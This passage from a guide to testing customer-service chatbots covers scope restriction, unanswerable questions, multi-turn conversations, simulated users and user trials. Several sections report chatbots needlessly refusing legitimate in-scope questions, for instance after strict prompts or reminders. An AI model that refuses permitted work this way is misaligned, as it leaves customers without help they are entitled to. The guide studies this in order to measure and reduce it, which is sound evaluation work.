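| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 60.05 |

Most models declined disguised questions much less often than plain ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were exceptions and declined nearly all of both kinds. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may well be better at staying within a scope.

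Mistral 24B scored higher than GPT-OSS 120B, but it declined 27 percent of the questions it should have answered, which would make it the worse choice for most shops. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 messages are in scope and 50 are plain off-topic questions. At the rates in the table, GPT-OSS would wrongly decline about six messages and wrongly answer about ten. Mistral would answer almost no off-topic questions but would wrongly decline about 255 legitimate ones. Even if GPT-OSS answered all 50 off-topic messages, it would make fewer than 60 mistakes.

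The same problem affects the two best models, whose scores are almost equal. With this mix of messages, Gemini 2.5 Pro would turn away about 50 customers with legitimate questions and Claude Opus 4.1 about two. The score weights the two rates equally, regardless of the shop's traffic or how serious each mistake is. The shop should therefore look at the two rates separately and apply them to its own traffic.

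OffTopicEval's questions also differ from those a shop's chatbot receives. Few customers ask exam questions, which are easier to recognise as off-topic than a question about concert tickets. The in-scope questions were probably easier than usual too, because the researchers replaced any that the annotators disagreed about. The acceptance rates count whether the chatbot accepted a question, regardless of whether it answered correctly, so the study measures how well chatbots follow a restriction but not whether the restriction reduces errors.

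### How an extra reminder changed the results

Lei and colleagues also tested two additions to the prompt. One placed a reminder after the user's message, telling the model to go back to its original instructions. Its effect varied greatly between models:

| | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 69.7% → 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% → 98.2% | 98.4% → 99.3% |
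| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% → 56.6% | 98.9% → 100% |

The reminder corrected nearly all of Llama's mistakes on plain off-topic questions, with almost no downside. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite already declined almost all of those questions, and the reminder made it turn away 43 percent of legitimate ones. All three models also declined more of the disguised questions, but Flash-Lite's score still fell from 79.9 to 71.4 because it turned away so many legitimate questions.

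The other addition had the model reduce each message to its simplest form before responding. Flash-Lite still accepted 82 percent of in-scope questions with this addition, more than with the first. With GPT-5, the two additions had almost the same effect.

Step-by-step reasoning and language can also shift the balance. Switching on reasoning lowered the share of plain off-topic questions that Qwen3 14B declined from 99 percent to 61 percent, but raised it from 82 percent to nearly all for the 30B model in the same family. Without reasoning, the 30B model accepted 85 percent of in-scope questions in English but only 71 percent in Hindi. The shop would miss the lower acceptance rate in Hindi if it tested only whether its chatbot declines off-topic questions.

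### Removing the answer from the documents

Off-topic questions are easy to collect, but it is harder to find on-topic questions that the documents definitely don't answer. Foo, Prasad and Khoo solve this problem in *Know Or Not* (2025), which describes a method and free software called KnowOrNot. Foo and Khoo work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Their method starts with a question that the documents do answer and then removes the answer:

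1. A language model splits the documents into single facts and writes a question and answer for each one.
2. A filter drops questions that are too similar to others, so that no remaining fact should give away the answer to another question.
3. For each question, the software removes the matching question-and-answer pair from the knowledge base and lets the chatbot use the rest.
4. A judge model checks whether the chatbot declined.

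For the shop, this would mean deleting the 14-day limit, leaving everything else about refunds in place and asking how long customers have to return headphones. The chatbot should reply that it doesn't know. Declining is the right response to every question in this test, so nobody has to decide case by case whether a refusal is right. The judge model's task is also simpler than grading facts, because it only has to check whether the chatbot tried to provide information. Any attempt counts as an answer, even if the information is correct.

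The researchers tried the method on 331 questions about Singapore government policies: 135 on immigration, 112 on pensions, 29 on health insurance and 55 on driving rules. The chatbot ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A basic prompt told it to cite its sources and say when it found nothing relevant, and a strict prompt told it to rely only on the material supplied. The chatbot received either all the remaining entries in the knowledge base or the five most similar to the question. With the basic prompt, the researchers also tried giving it no material at all. The published percentages work out to these numbers of questions:

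| Prompt | Material supplied | Declined | Answered fully or partly correctly | Answered mostly wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 6 | 78 | 247 |
| Basic | All remaining entries | 88 | 64 | 179 |
| Basic | Five closest entries | 133 | 59 | 139 |
| Strict | All remaining entries | 163 | 42 | 126 |
| Strict | Five closest entries | 201 | 43 | 87 |

With the five closest entries, the strict prompt reduced the number of mostly wrong answers from 139 to 87. It also made the chatbot withhold some answers that would have been right, but the number of fully or partly correct answers fell by only about 16. At least two-thirds of the answers the chatbot gave were mostly wrong, so refusing was usually the better response. Even the best combination answered 130 questions that it should have declined.

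The chatbot almost never declined to answer when it had no material. When it did have material, it declined less often with all the remaining entries than with only the five closest, whichever prompt it used. This may be because a larger collection is more likely to contain something that looks like an answer.

The results also varied by topic. The chatbot declined most often on driving rules, at over 80 percent, followed by health insurance at 75 percent. Foo and colleagues suggest that this reflects how simple or specialised each subject is, but this is speculative because they had one dataset of each type and only 29 questions on health insurance. They advise each organisation to test its own documents, and that advice doesn't depend on their explanation.

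The researchers also tested whether a model with web search could catch wrong answers afterwards. It was right almost 99 percent of the time when it labeled an answer false, but it also labeled 59 percent of the mostly wrong answers as factual. A shop using such a checker could trust its warnings but couldn't assume that unflagged answers were correct.

GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark* applies the method to a range of models and reports how often each declines to answer and how accurate its answers are. That is useful for choosing a model, but the shop's own prompt and search could change the result as much as they did here.

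### Measuring needless refusals with the same questions

A chatbot should decline every question in KnowOrNot, so one that declined everything would get a perfect refusal rate. To catch such a chatbot, the shop can run each question twice, once with the fact needed to answer it removed and once with that fact in place. A good chatbot declines in the first run and answers in the second.

Suppose the shop's chatbot declines 40 percent of questions with the fact removed when it has a basic prompt, and 61 percent with a strict one, about the same as in Singapore. In the run with the fact in place, it needlessly declines 3 percent with the basic prompt and 15 percent with the strict one (these two figures are invented). If the documents answer 900 of every 1,000 questions that customers ask, the results are:

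| | Basic prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the 100 questions not covered | 60 | 39 |
| Needless refusals among the 900 covered | 27 | 135 |

The strict prompt prevents 21 unsupported answers but causes 108 needless refusals. If the documents covered only half of the questions, it would prevent 105 unsupported answers and cause 60 needless refusals. The shop therefore needs to estimate what share of its customers' questions the documents cover before it can choose a prompt.

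The second run may also show that refusals have different causes. If the search didn't return the passage with the answer, the chatbot was right to decline, and the shop should improve the search. If the search did return the passage and the chatbot still declined, the prompt is probably too strict.

### Detecting questions that the documents don't answer

A similarity threshold works well for questions on unrelated subjects but much less well for a missing fact. If the shop removes the 14-day limit from its knowledge base, a question about the limit will still closely match the passages on postage and processing time. Here are invented similarity scores for the best remaining passage:

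| Question | Best match | Similarity | Can the documents answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the return postage? | Postage rule | 0.91 | Yes |
| How long do I have to return headphones? | Postage rule | 0.84 | No, the limit is missing |
| can i send buds back if opened | In-ear exception | 0.66 | Yes |
| Who won the match last night? | Opening hours | 0.21 | No, it is off topic |

A threshold of 0.5 would block the football question but not the one about the time limit. Any threshold that blocked both would also block the carelessly worded question about in-ear headphones, which the documents do answer.

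A model that reads the question together with the passages can do better, because it can check whether the passages contain a time limit instead of whether they concern returns. Joren and colleagues tested this kind of sufficiency check. It needs an extra model call for every question, so the shop could first use a low similarity threshold to reject obviously unrelated messages and run the slower check only on the rest.

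Developers can test such a detector by itself before they connect it to the chatbot. They add some off-topic questions to those from the two KnowOrNot runs, then count how many unanswerable questions the detector flags and how many answerable ones it flags by mistake. They should report results for questions about missing facts separately from results for off-topic questions. Otherwise, if most of the unanswerable questions are off-topic, a detector that flags all of those but only half of the questions about missing facts would still score well.

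### America.gov and the definition of scope

To test scope restriction, testers need an agreed list of what the chatbot should answer. Grading becomes difficult when the public can't tell which questions are in scope, as happened with the US government's chatbot.

President Donald Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 to give people easier access to federal information and services. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot contradicted some of his claims on its first day. Asked about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it said that official federal assessments had found none on a scale that changed the outcome. On 30 September it declined the same question, saying it did not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections. But when asked about Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was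 the worst ever, it still said that official price data did not support the claim.

The chatbot's refusals were not consistent. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the morning of 30 September the chatbot declined to say who had won the 2020 election, while telling a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that day, Lotz was getting answers again.

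The cause of the refusals is unknown. The headline of *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) attributes them to the White House, but The Straits Times reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information. Experts who spoke to Lotz offered several explanations. The question may be so close to the boundary of what the model classifies as political that the response depends on chance. The site runs on two models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, which may respond to the question differently. The site can also store answers and reuse them for up to two hours. The operators may also have set limits that suit the president or his party.

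Repeated testing could have narrowed down the possible causes. If chance were responsible, a tester who asked the question 50 times in an hour, with small changes in wording to avoid stored answers, would get a mixture of answers and refusals. A new instruction would more likely cause a sudden change for everyone at about the same time. But only the operators could confirm the cause, because they can see the instructions and which model gave each answer.

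Even then, testers would have to know which response was right. Lotz was told that the chatbot answers "questions about U.S. government services and official information" but does not provide political commentary, "including election results". The count of electoral votes is official information, so the question is within the scope according to the first part of that reply but outside it according to the second. A grader could therefore count either the answer or the refusal as an error, depending on which part they follow.

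In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a doctor and CBS News's medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. It got some right and some wrong. The site's promise is "simple answers only from official government sources". An operator should also decide in advance whether the chatbot has to pass a test of groundedness, which checks its answers against official pages, or a test of accuracy, which checks them against medical evidence, or else report both results.

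The shop can avoid such disputes by writing down its scope before the test, with pairs of similar questions on either side of the boundary:

| Answer | Decline and refer elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Does your warranty cover water damage? | Does my home insurance cover water damage? |
| How do I report a faulty charger? | Can I sue you over a faulty charger? |
| Are these headphones compatible with my phone? | Which phone should I buy from another shop? |

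Two people should sort a sample of real customer messages using this list, without seeing each other's decisions. If they often disagree, the definition needs more work, and mistakes on those messages are not yet evidence against the chatbot. When the shop changes the scope, it has to update the reference answers, because a refusal that was an error last month may now be correct. It should then test both the old and new versions of the chatbot against the new list, so that a change in the rules isn't mistaken for a change in the chatbot.

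## Testing whole conversations

Customers rarely give all the relevant details in one message. Someone may write "Can I return these?", answer a question about which headphones they bought, ask about postage and only then mention that the box is open. A chatbot that does well on single questions can still fail this customer, for example by promising a refund before it knows which headphones they have.

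### Why conversations are harder to test

In a test of single questions, every version of the chatbot receives the same questions, but in a conversation each reply affects what the user writes next. If the chatbot asks whether the headphones are in-ear, the customer will probably answer. If it explains the rules for both kinds, the customer may go straight on to postage. Both conversations can be good, so no single reference answer covers them.

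The number of possible conversations also grows very quickly with the number of turns, so testers can try only a small sample. Suppose that at each turn the user can answer the chatbot's question, ask a new one, correct a detail, change their mind or complain. Over six turns, that gives 5⁶ = 15,625 paths, even if each kind of message has only one wording.

More turns also give the chatbot more chances to go wrong. If it makes an error in 3 percent of its turns, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in eight turns is:

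1 − 0.97⁸ = 22%

As in a chain of steps, errors in a conversation usually aren't independent, because early mistakes carry forward. A chatbot that mistakes in-ear headphones for over-ear ones will base every later answer on the wrong product. The share of conversations with an error may therefore be well below 22 percent, so testers need to count conversations with errors as well as turns with errors.

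### Scripts and replays

With a fixed script, testers write all the user's messages in advance. Scripts take little work, and both versions of the chatbot receive the same messages, so it's easier to see what a mitigation changed. They work best if each message makes sense whatever the chatbot says and the last one has an answer that testers can check. But the messages can't change in response to the chatbot. If it asks for the purchase date and the next line of the script is about postage, the chatbot scores worse for asking a sensible question.

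Replays take the user's messages from logged conversations, so the wording and the problems are real. Wang and colleagues replayed LinkedIn's past support conversations and added invented edge cases before they tried their system on live traffic.

A recorded message may no longer fit the conversation once the chatbot's reply changes. Suppose a customer in the log asked, "Can I return my headphones?" The old chatbot replied, "Are they in-ear or over-ear?" and the customer wrote, "The first one." The new version replies to the same question with, "Yes, within 14 days. Shall I email you a return label or post one?" The replay sends "The first one," and the chatbot emails a label. The transcript looks fine, but the customer never chose an emailed label, and the chatbot still has no record that the headphones are in-ear.

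Testers can avoid this by giving the new version the recorded conversation up to a certain point and grading only its next reply. The customer's last message then always fits the replies before it. But those replies come from the old version, so the test can't show whether the new version would have made a mistake earlier or recovered from it.

Recorded conversations also don't show whether a drop in quality comes from the conversation itself. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' follow-up questions, GPT-5's average score from a judge model fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, but follow-up questions may be harder than first ones.

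### Simulated users and human testers

Unlike a script, a simulated user (a language model playing the customer) can respond to whatever the chatbot writes. Its instructions need four parts:

| Part | Example for the shop |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a refund for a pair of headphones |
| Facts known | They are in-ear, you bought them ten days ago, and you have opened the box |
| Manner | Write short messages, and mention the open box only if asked |
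| Stopping rule | Stop when you have a clear decision, when the chatbot passes you to a person, or after eight messages |

The facts should include only what a customer would know. If the instructions also contain the refund policy, the simulated user may correct the chatbot's mistakes and make it look better than it is. The test will miss later errors if the simulated user stops after two messages, but without a limit it may push the chatbot into errors that few customers would see.

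Human testers can play the same parts from the same instructions. They misread replies, lose patience and leave things out without being told to. But they are slow and expensive, and they are still acting, with none of their own money at stake. The shop could run scripts after every change, use simulated users to cover many situations, and have people repeat a smaller selection before a pilot with real customers.

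### Grading a conversation

Testers can grade each turn, the final outcome, or both. To grade by turn, they check every reply against the facts, taking into account what the user has written so far. This shows where a conversation first went wrong.

Grading by outcome means checking whether the customer got the right result. This is easy to automate if the chatbot changes records. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of airline and retail customer service, compares the final state of a database with the expected one, which shows, for example, whether the right order was cancelled. If the chatbot only answers questions, a grader can read the conversation and write down what the customer would now believe about the refund, then compare that with the policy.

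The two methods can give different results. If a chatbot wrongly gives a 30-day limit in its second reply and corrects it in the fifth, scoring by turn counts an error, but the outcome is right. Another chatbot may write only true sentences but never mention the exception for opened in-ear headphones. Scoring by turn then finds no error, but the outcome can still be wrong.

The result of an outcome check can also differ from the judgment of the people in the conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these differences arise because the check can't give credit for a different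 but valid solution. But customers can also leave satisfied without noticing that the chatbot changed the wrong order, so the shop needs both measures.

Testers can also apply the strict score for repeated single questions to conversations, by running each conversation several times and passing it only if every run succeeds. A chatbot that succeeds at a task 75 percent of the time has a 32 percent chance of succeeding four times in a row.

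### The same task in one message or several

To measure how much worse a chatbot does when a task is spread over a conversation, testers need to give it the same task both in a single message and in pieces over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* with 600 tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. One problem asks how long it takes to have 60 snowballs ready if someone makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before that person is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the target number, the production rate and the melting rate in later messages.

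The researchers tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 in three ways: with the original task, with all its pieces listed in one message, and with a simulated user who revealed at most one piece per message. They ran everything ten times, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

Average performance fell from 90 percent with the whole task to 65 percent in conversation. The average relative loss across the six kinds of task was 39 percent. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models given all the pieces in one list kept 95.1 percent of their original performance. The scoring also favored the models, because a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. The model could therefore make several attempts, and later messages couldn't lead it away from a correct answer.

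The models' reliability fell much more than their ability. The researchers measured ability by the 90th percentile of a task's ten scores, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, ability fell by 16 percent, while unreliability more than doubled. The gap between a good run and a bad run of the same task averaged about 50 points. Running each conversation only once could therefore badly mislead the shop, especially if it compares two versions.

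The models often answered too early, filled in missing details with guesses and then relied on their own wrong answers. The shop's chatbot might likewise answer "Can I return my headphones?" with a long explanation for over-ear headphones and stick to it after the customer mentions that they are in-ear. An instruction to ask for missing facts first might help, but Laban and colleagues deliberately gave none, so their results describe the models' default behaviour.

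"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested whether repeating information helps. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 93.0 percent when it got the whole task in one message and 59.1 percent when it got the task in pieces over a conversation. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every new message raised the second score to 65.3 percent. Restating everything in a final message raised it to 76.6 percent, but in real use it isn't possible to predict which message will be the last. Even with the temperature set to zero, good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points.

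The simulated user was a language model, so it could make mistakes. The researchers read several hundred conversations and found errors by the simulated user or the automatic grading steps in fewer than 5 percent of them. In fewer than 2 percent of the conversations, the errors put the tested model at a disadvantage. Any organisation that uses simulated users should do a similar check.

The simulated user always stayed on the subject and eventually supplied all the information, so Laban and colleagues think they probably underestimated the problem in real conversations. Few people reveal exactly one fact per message, which might make real conversations easier, but in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting a task into just two pieces was enough to cause the loss.

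Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models perform worse in multi-turn conversation because they misunderstand what the user wants, not because they lose any ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, provide some support for this. They trained small models to respond in conversation as they would to a single message, and the models recovered 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. This suggests that the loss is a learned behavior that training can change.

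### Newer models and chatbots with retrieval

Newer models have the same problem, but how much they lose depends heavily on the task. When Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss fell from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent.

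Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested models with scripted users who also changed details and switched tasks. After six such steps, GPT 5.5's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 99.0 to 80.5 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 98 to 82 percent on arithmetic problems, but only from 86 to 84 percent on software repairs.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found an even sharper contrast. Across eight models, accuracy fell from 91.7 percent with one message to 55.4 percent over several turns, but some models could write code almost as well as before:

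| | Code, one message → several | Database queries, one message → several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 94% → 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 94% → 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% → 99% | 99% → 42% |

Three different models ended up within a percentage point of each other on database queries, which is odd. The test itself may cause part of the loss, for example by scoring only the final reply when a model might have given the right query earlier.

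Models also have trouble with information that has changed. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a user revised a price several times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an old one that was still in its earlier replies. In a different kind of error, Grok 4.5 recalled that a user owned a cat and that lilies are toxic to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to them. The shop should therefore test whether its chatbot applies facts from earlier in the conversation, not just whether it can repeat them.

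If a chatbot uses retrieval, conversation can also affect what the search finds. A customer's last message may be "And if I've opened them?", which mentions neither headphones nor refunds. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) measured this with 750 questions that needed facts from several passages. The study tested ten models with seven search methods and without search, in 1.5 million simulated conversations.

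Answer scores, which measured how many words matched the reference answer, fell by an average of 11.7 percent when the search used all the user's messages so far. They fell by 16.3 percent when the search used only the latest message. Using all the messages was better for six of the seven search methods, but worse for keyword search.

Rewording the question caused part of the drop in scores. When the researchers put a question's clues into one message in conversational form, the share of relevant passages that keyword search returned in its top five fell from 45.6 to 18.6 percent. But better search wouldn't solve the whole problem, because even when the search found every relevant passage both for the original question and over the course of the conversation, scores were still 11.6 points lower in the conversation.

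The search method that did best on single questions also lost the most points in conversation. Similarly, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that language models' ranking on single messages didn't match their ranking by how much they lost in conversation. So the shop should compare search methods and models in conversations as well, and save the passages retrieved at every turn.

### Errors of procedure

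A chatbot can fail a customer without making a single false statement, for example by booking a repair before asking which product is broken. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, call this procedural hallucination. They distinguish four types, which they illustrate with a user called Mark who wants to book an apartment viewing and has just given his name:

| Error | What the chatbot does next |
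|---|---|
| Follows the wrong procedure | Starts an apartment search and asks about his budget |
| Skips, repeats or reorders steps | Announces that the viewing is booked without asking which apartment |
| Pursues a different goal | Suggests co-living instead |
| Adds a competing goal | Asks him to confirm his name again, because it now confirms every detail |

DialFork is a collection of 36,278 simulated conversations for testing whether software can detect such errors. The researchers started with 2,134 conversations in which a model followed the right procedure. They then ran each one again from the same starting conditions and, at one of four points, gave the model an instruction that caused one of the four errors. The new conversation is therefore almost identical to the original up to that point, and testers know where it should go wrong.

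Thirty people checked a sample of conversations. When told which instruction the researchers had added, they confirmed the faulty behaviour in 91 percent of the altered conversations. They placed its start within one turn of the right point in 77 percent of cases.

A simple detector learned which kinds of turn normally follow each other in correct conversations, and flagged unlikely sequences as they happened. It flagged 94 percent of the faulty conversations and was off by about two turns on average when locating the error. Five language models that read the whole conversation without the written procedure flagged 72 to 83 percent and were off by 4.5 to 6.5 turns. When given the procedure, they flagged 93 to 97 percent, and the best was off by 1.8 turns. If the shop uses a judge model to look for these errors, it should include the procedure in the judge's instructions.

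The simple detector also flagged 12 percent of the correct conversations. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 test conversations contained a procedural error, the detector would flag about 47 of those and about 119 correct ones. The shop could use the detector to choose conversations for people to read, but not to count errors. DialFork also can't show how often chatbots make procedural errors, because the researchers planted all the errors in it.

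### Simulated users compared with people

Results from simulated users are useful only if the chatbot does about as well with real ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing τ-bench's simulated users with their 451 participants while keeping the same customer service agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users, depending on which of 31 language models played them. It completed more tasks with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

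The simulated users were easier to help. A simulated customer might give a full name, email address, order number and purchase date in the first message, while a person might write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah." Of GPT-4o's messages, 1 percent were short and 49 percent were polite, compared with 29 percent and 15 percent of people's. People were also more likely to complain when something went wrong.

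More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically for this than it did with real people, probably because those models were bad at following the task. One sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. In a small test on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5 mini to behave more like a person made some of its behaviour more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

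Simulated users can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a retail agent based on GPT-4o with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks of six levels of difficulty, according to how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. These are some of the results for US participants:

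| | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderately difficult tasks | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

The averages are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The typical gap at a given level was about 15 points. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance, since a task that fails five times in a row can still succeed on the sixth. But the shop can't assume that the tasks its chatbot fails with simulated users are the ones customers will have trouble with.

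The choice of simulated user also affects the results. Across all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who upgraded the simulated user along with the chatbot could mistake those nine points for an improvement in the chatbot.

An average can also hide differences between groups of customers. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white US participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, although the second rate is based on only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

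Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of the failures with simulated users but only 24 percent of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding something or carrying out only part of the task. Some of these mistakes may come from the study, because participants can misread an assigned task in a way that customers with a real problem wouldn't. But customers also make mistakes, and a good chatbot helps users notice their mistakes.

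These differences can change whether a mitigation appears to work. Suppose the shop instructs its chatbot to ask for missing details. If simulated users give every detail in their first message, the chatbot has nothing to ask and the instruction will seem useless. With customers who write only "Can I return these?", it may prevent many errors. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the versions still rank in the same order. For the shop, that means having people talk to the chatbot both with and without the instruction.

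### Consistency tests without reference answers

The shop can find some errors without a reference answer by checking whether the chatbot contradicts itself. It can ask "Can I return opened in-ear headphones?" in one conversation and "Do you refuse returns of in-ear headphones once the box is open?" in another. If the chatbot says yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. The shop can also give the same facts in a different order, or all at once in one conversation and one by one in another.

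These tests can provide a minimum error rate. Suppose the shop asks each of 200 questions in two ways and gets contradictory answers to 24 of them. At least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so at least 24 of the 400 answers, or 6 percent, are wrong. The real rate may be much higher, because the chatbot can also give the same wrong answer both times.

IMDA recommends a similar method, perturbation testing, to look for bias. Testers change one attribute and compare the results. If the shop changes only the customer's name, the refund decision should stay the same. If it changes the purchase date from 10 days ago to 20, the decision should change. A chatbot that always gives the same answer would pass the first test but fail the second.

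A user can also suggest a change and then reject it. Chen, Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who is buying four bags, suggests two instead and then decides to stay with four. The right total is still $300, but models sometimes calculate the price of two. Across the eight models, accuracy over several turns fell from 55.4 to 47.4 percent when the user suggested and rejected a change. Even two harmless questions to clarify a detail lowered it to 51.0 percent. The researchers had reference answers for these tasks, but the shop could compare the chatbot's final answers with and without the rejected suggestion.

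Before concluding that the suggestion changed the answer, the shop should run the unchanged conversation several times to see how often the answer varies anyway. It also has to decide what counts as a contradiction. "You have 14 days" and "You have 14 days, unless you have opened in-ear headphones" conflict only for customers who have opened in-ear headphones, but the first is incomplete. A judge model can pick out pairs that seem to conflict, and the person responsible for the policy can then decide which answer is right and add it to the reference answers.

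## Trials with real users and the decision to release

A chatbot can state the right rule and still leave its user with the wrong idea if the user leaves out a detail or stops reading after the first sentence. Simulated users are a poor guide to how often this happens. An organisation therefore needs to test its chatbot with real users before release, and to decide before the trial which results would be good enough to release it.

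### A randomised trial of medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, led by the University of Oxford, in which 1,298 adults in the UK responded to medical scenarios. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

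Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, because otherwise any difference between the groups might only reflect what kind of person chooses to ask a chatbot about their health. Three groups each used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searched the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service's website. Each group produced 600 responses.

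The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models. This table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

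The first loss occurred because participants often didn't give the models the information they needed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Two people described almost the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

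The second loss occurred because participants couldn't tell which suggestions were right. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The control group's odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots. All four groups were about equally good at choosing a course of action. They were right 43 percent of the time overall, compared with 20 percent for random guessing and an average of 56.3 percent for the models alone.

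Neither of the usual substitutes for human participants would have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model answered over 80 percent of the questions for a scenario correctly, but people using that model got the scenario right less than 20 percent of the time.

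Simulated users chose the right course of action 57.3 percent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, so they did much better than people. Their scores also did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. With GPT-4o, when simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated.

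Participants in the trial were playing a part, and someone with a real headache might describe it more or less carefully. The models also had an advantage when tested without users, because they received a complete case history written by doctors, which no patient would type out. All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues, who released a first version of the study in April 2025, expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better too. The trial is therefore weak evidence about current chatbots, but it shows that a high score without users can't replace a test with them.

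The electronics shop could run a similar but smaller trial. It could give people a card describing a purchase, have half use the chatbot and half the website, and then ask whether they can return the headphones, by what date and who pays for the return. If 60 percent of people get this right with the website and 70 percent with the chatbot, the shop needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

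The shop should also measure the three stages in the table. If the chatbot gives the right rule when it has all the facts but not in conversation, it probably needs to ask more questions. If the right rule appears in the conversation but not in the customer's final answer, the chatbot's replies may be too long or put the important part last.

### The pilots of GOV.UK Chat

People in a pilot ask their own questions instead of playing a role. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, which uses the government's published guidance to answer questions. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports a few hallucinations in an earlier GDS experiment, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users in that experiment dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

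The developers then set six criteria, which they describe in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

| Criterion | What graders check |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | Whether the answer keeps to the GOV.UK passages found |
| Relevance and answer rate | Whether the chatbot addresses the question, and handles out-of-scope questions properly |
| Factual accuracy | Whether every fact agrees with GOV.UK |
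| Factual completeness | Whether any necessary detail is missing |
| Reliability | Whether the chatbot performs consistently |
| Reputational safety | Whether the answer could be inappropriate or embarrass the government |

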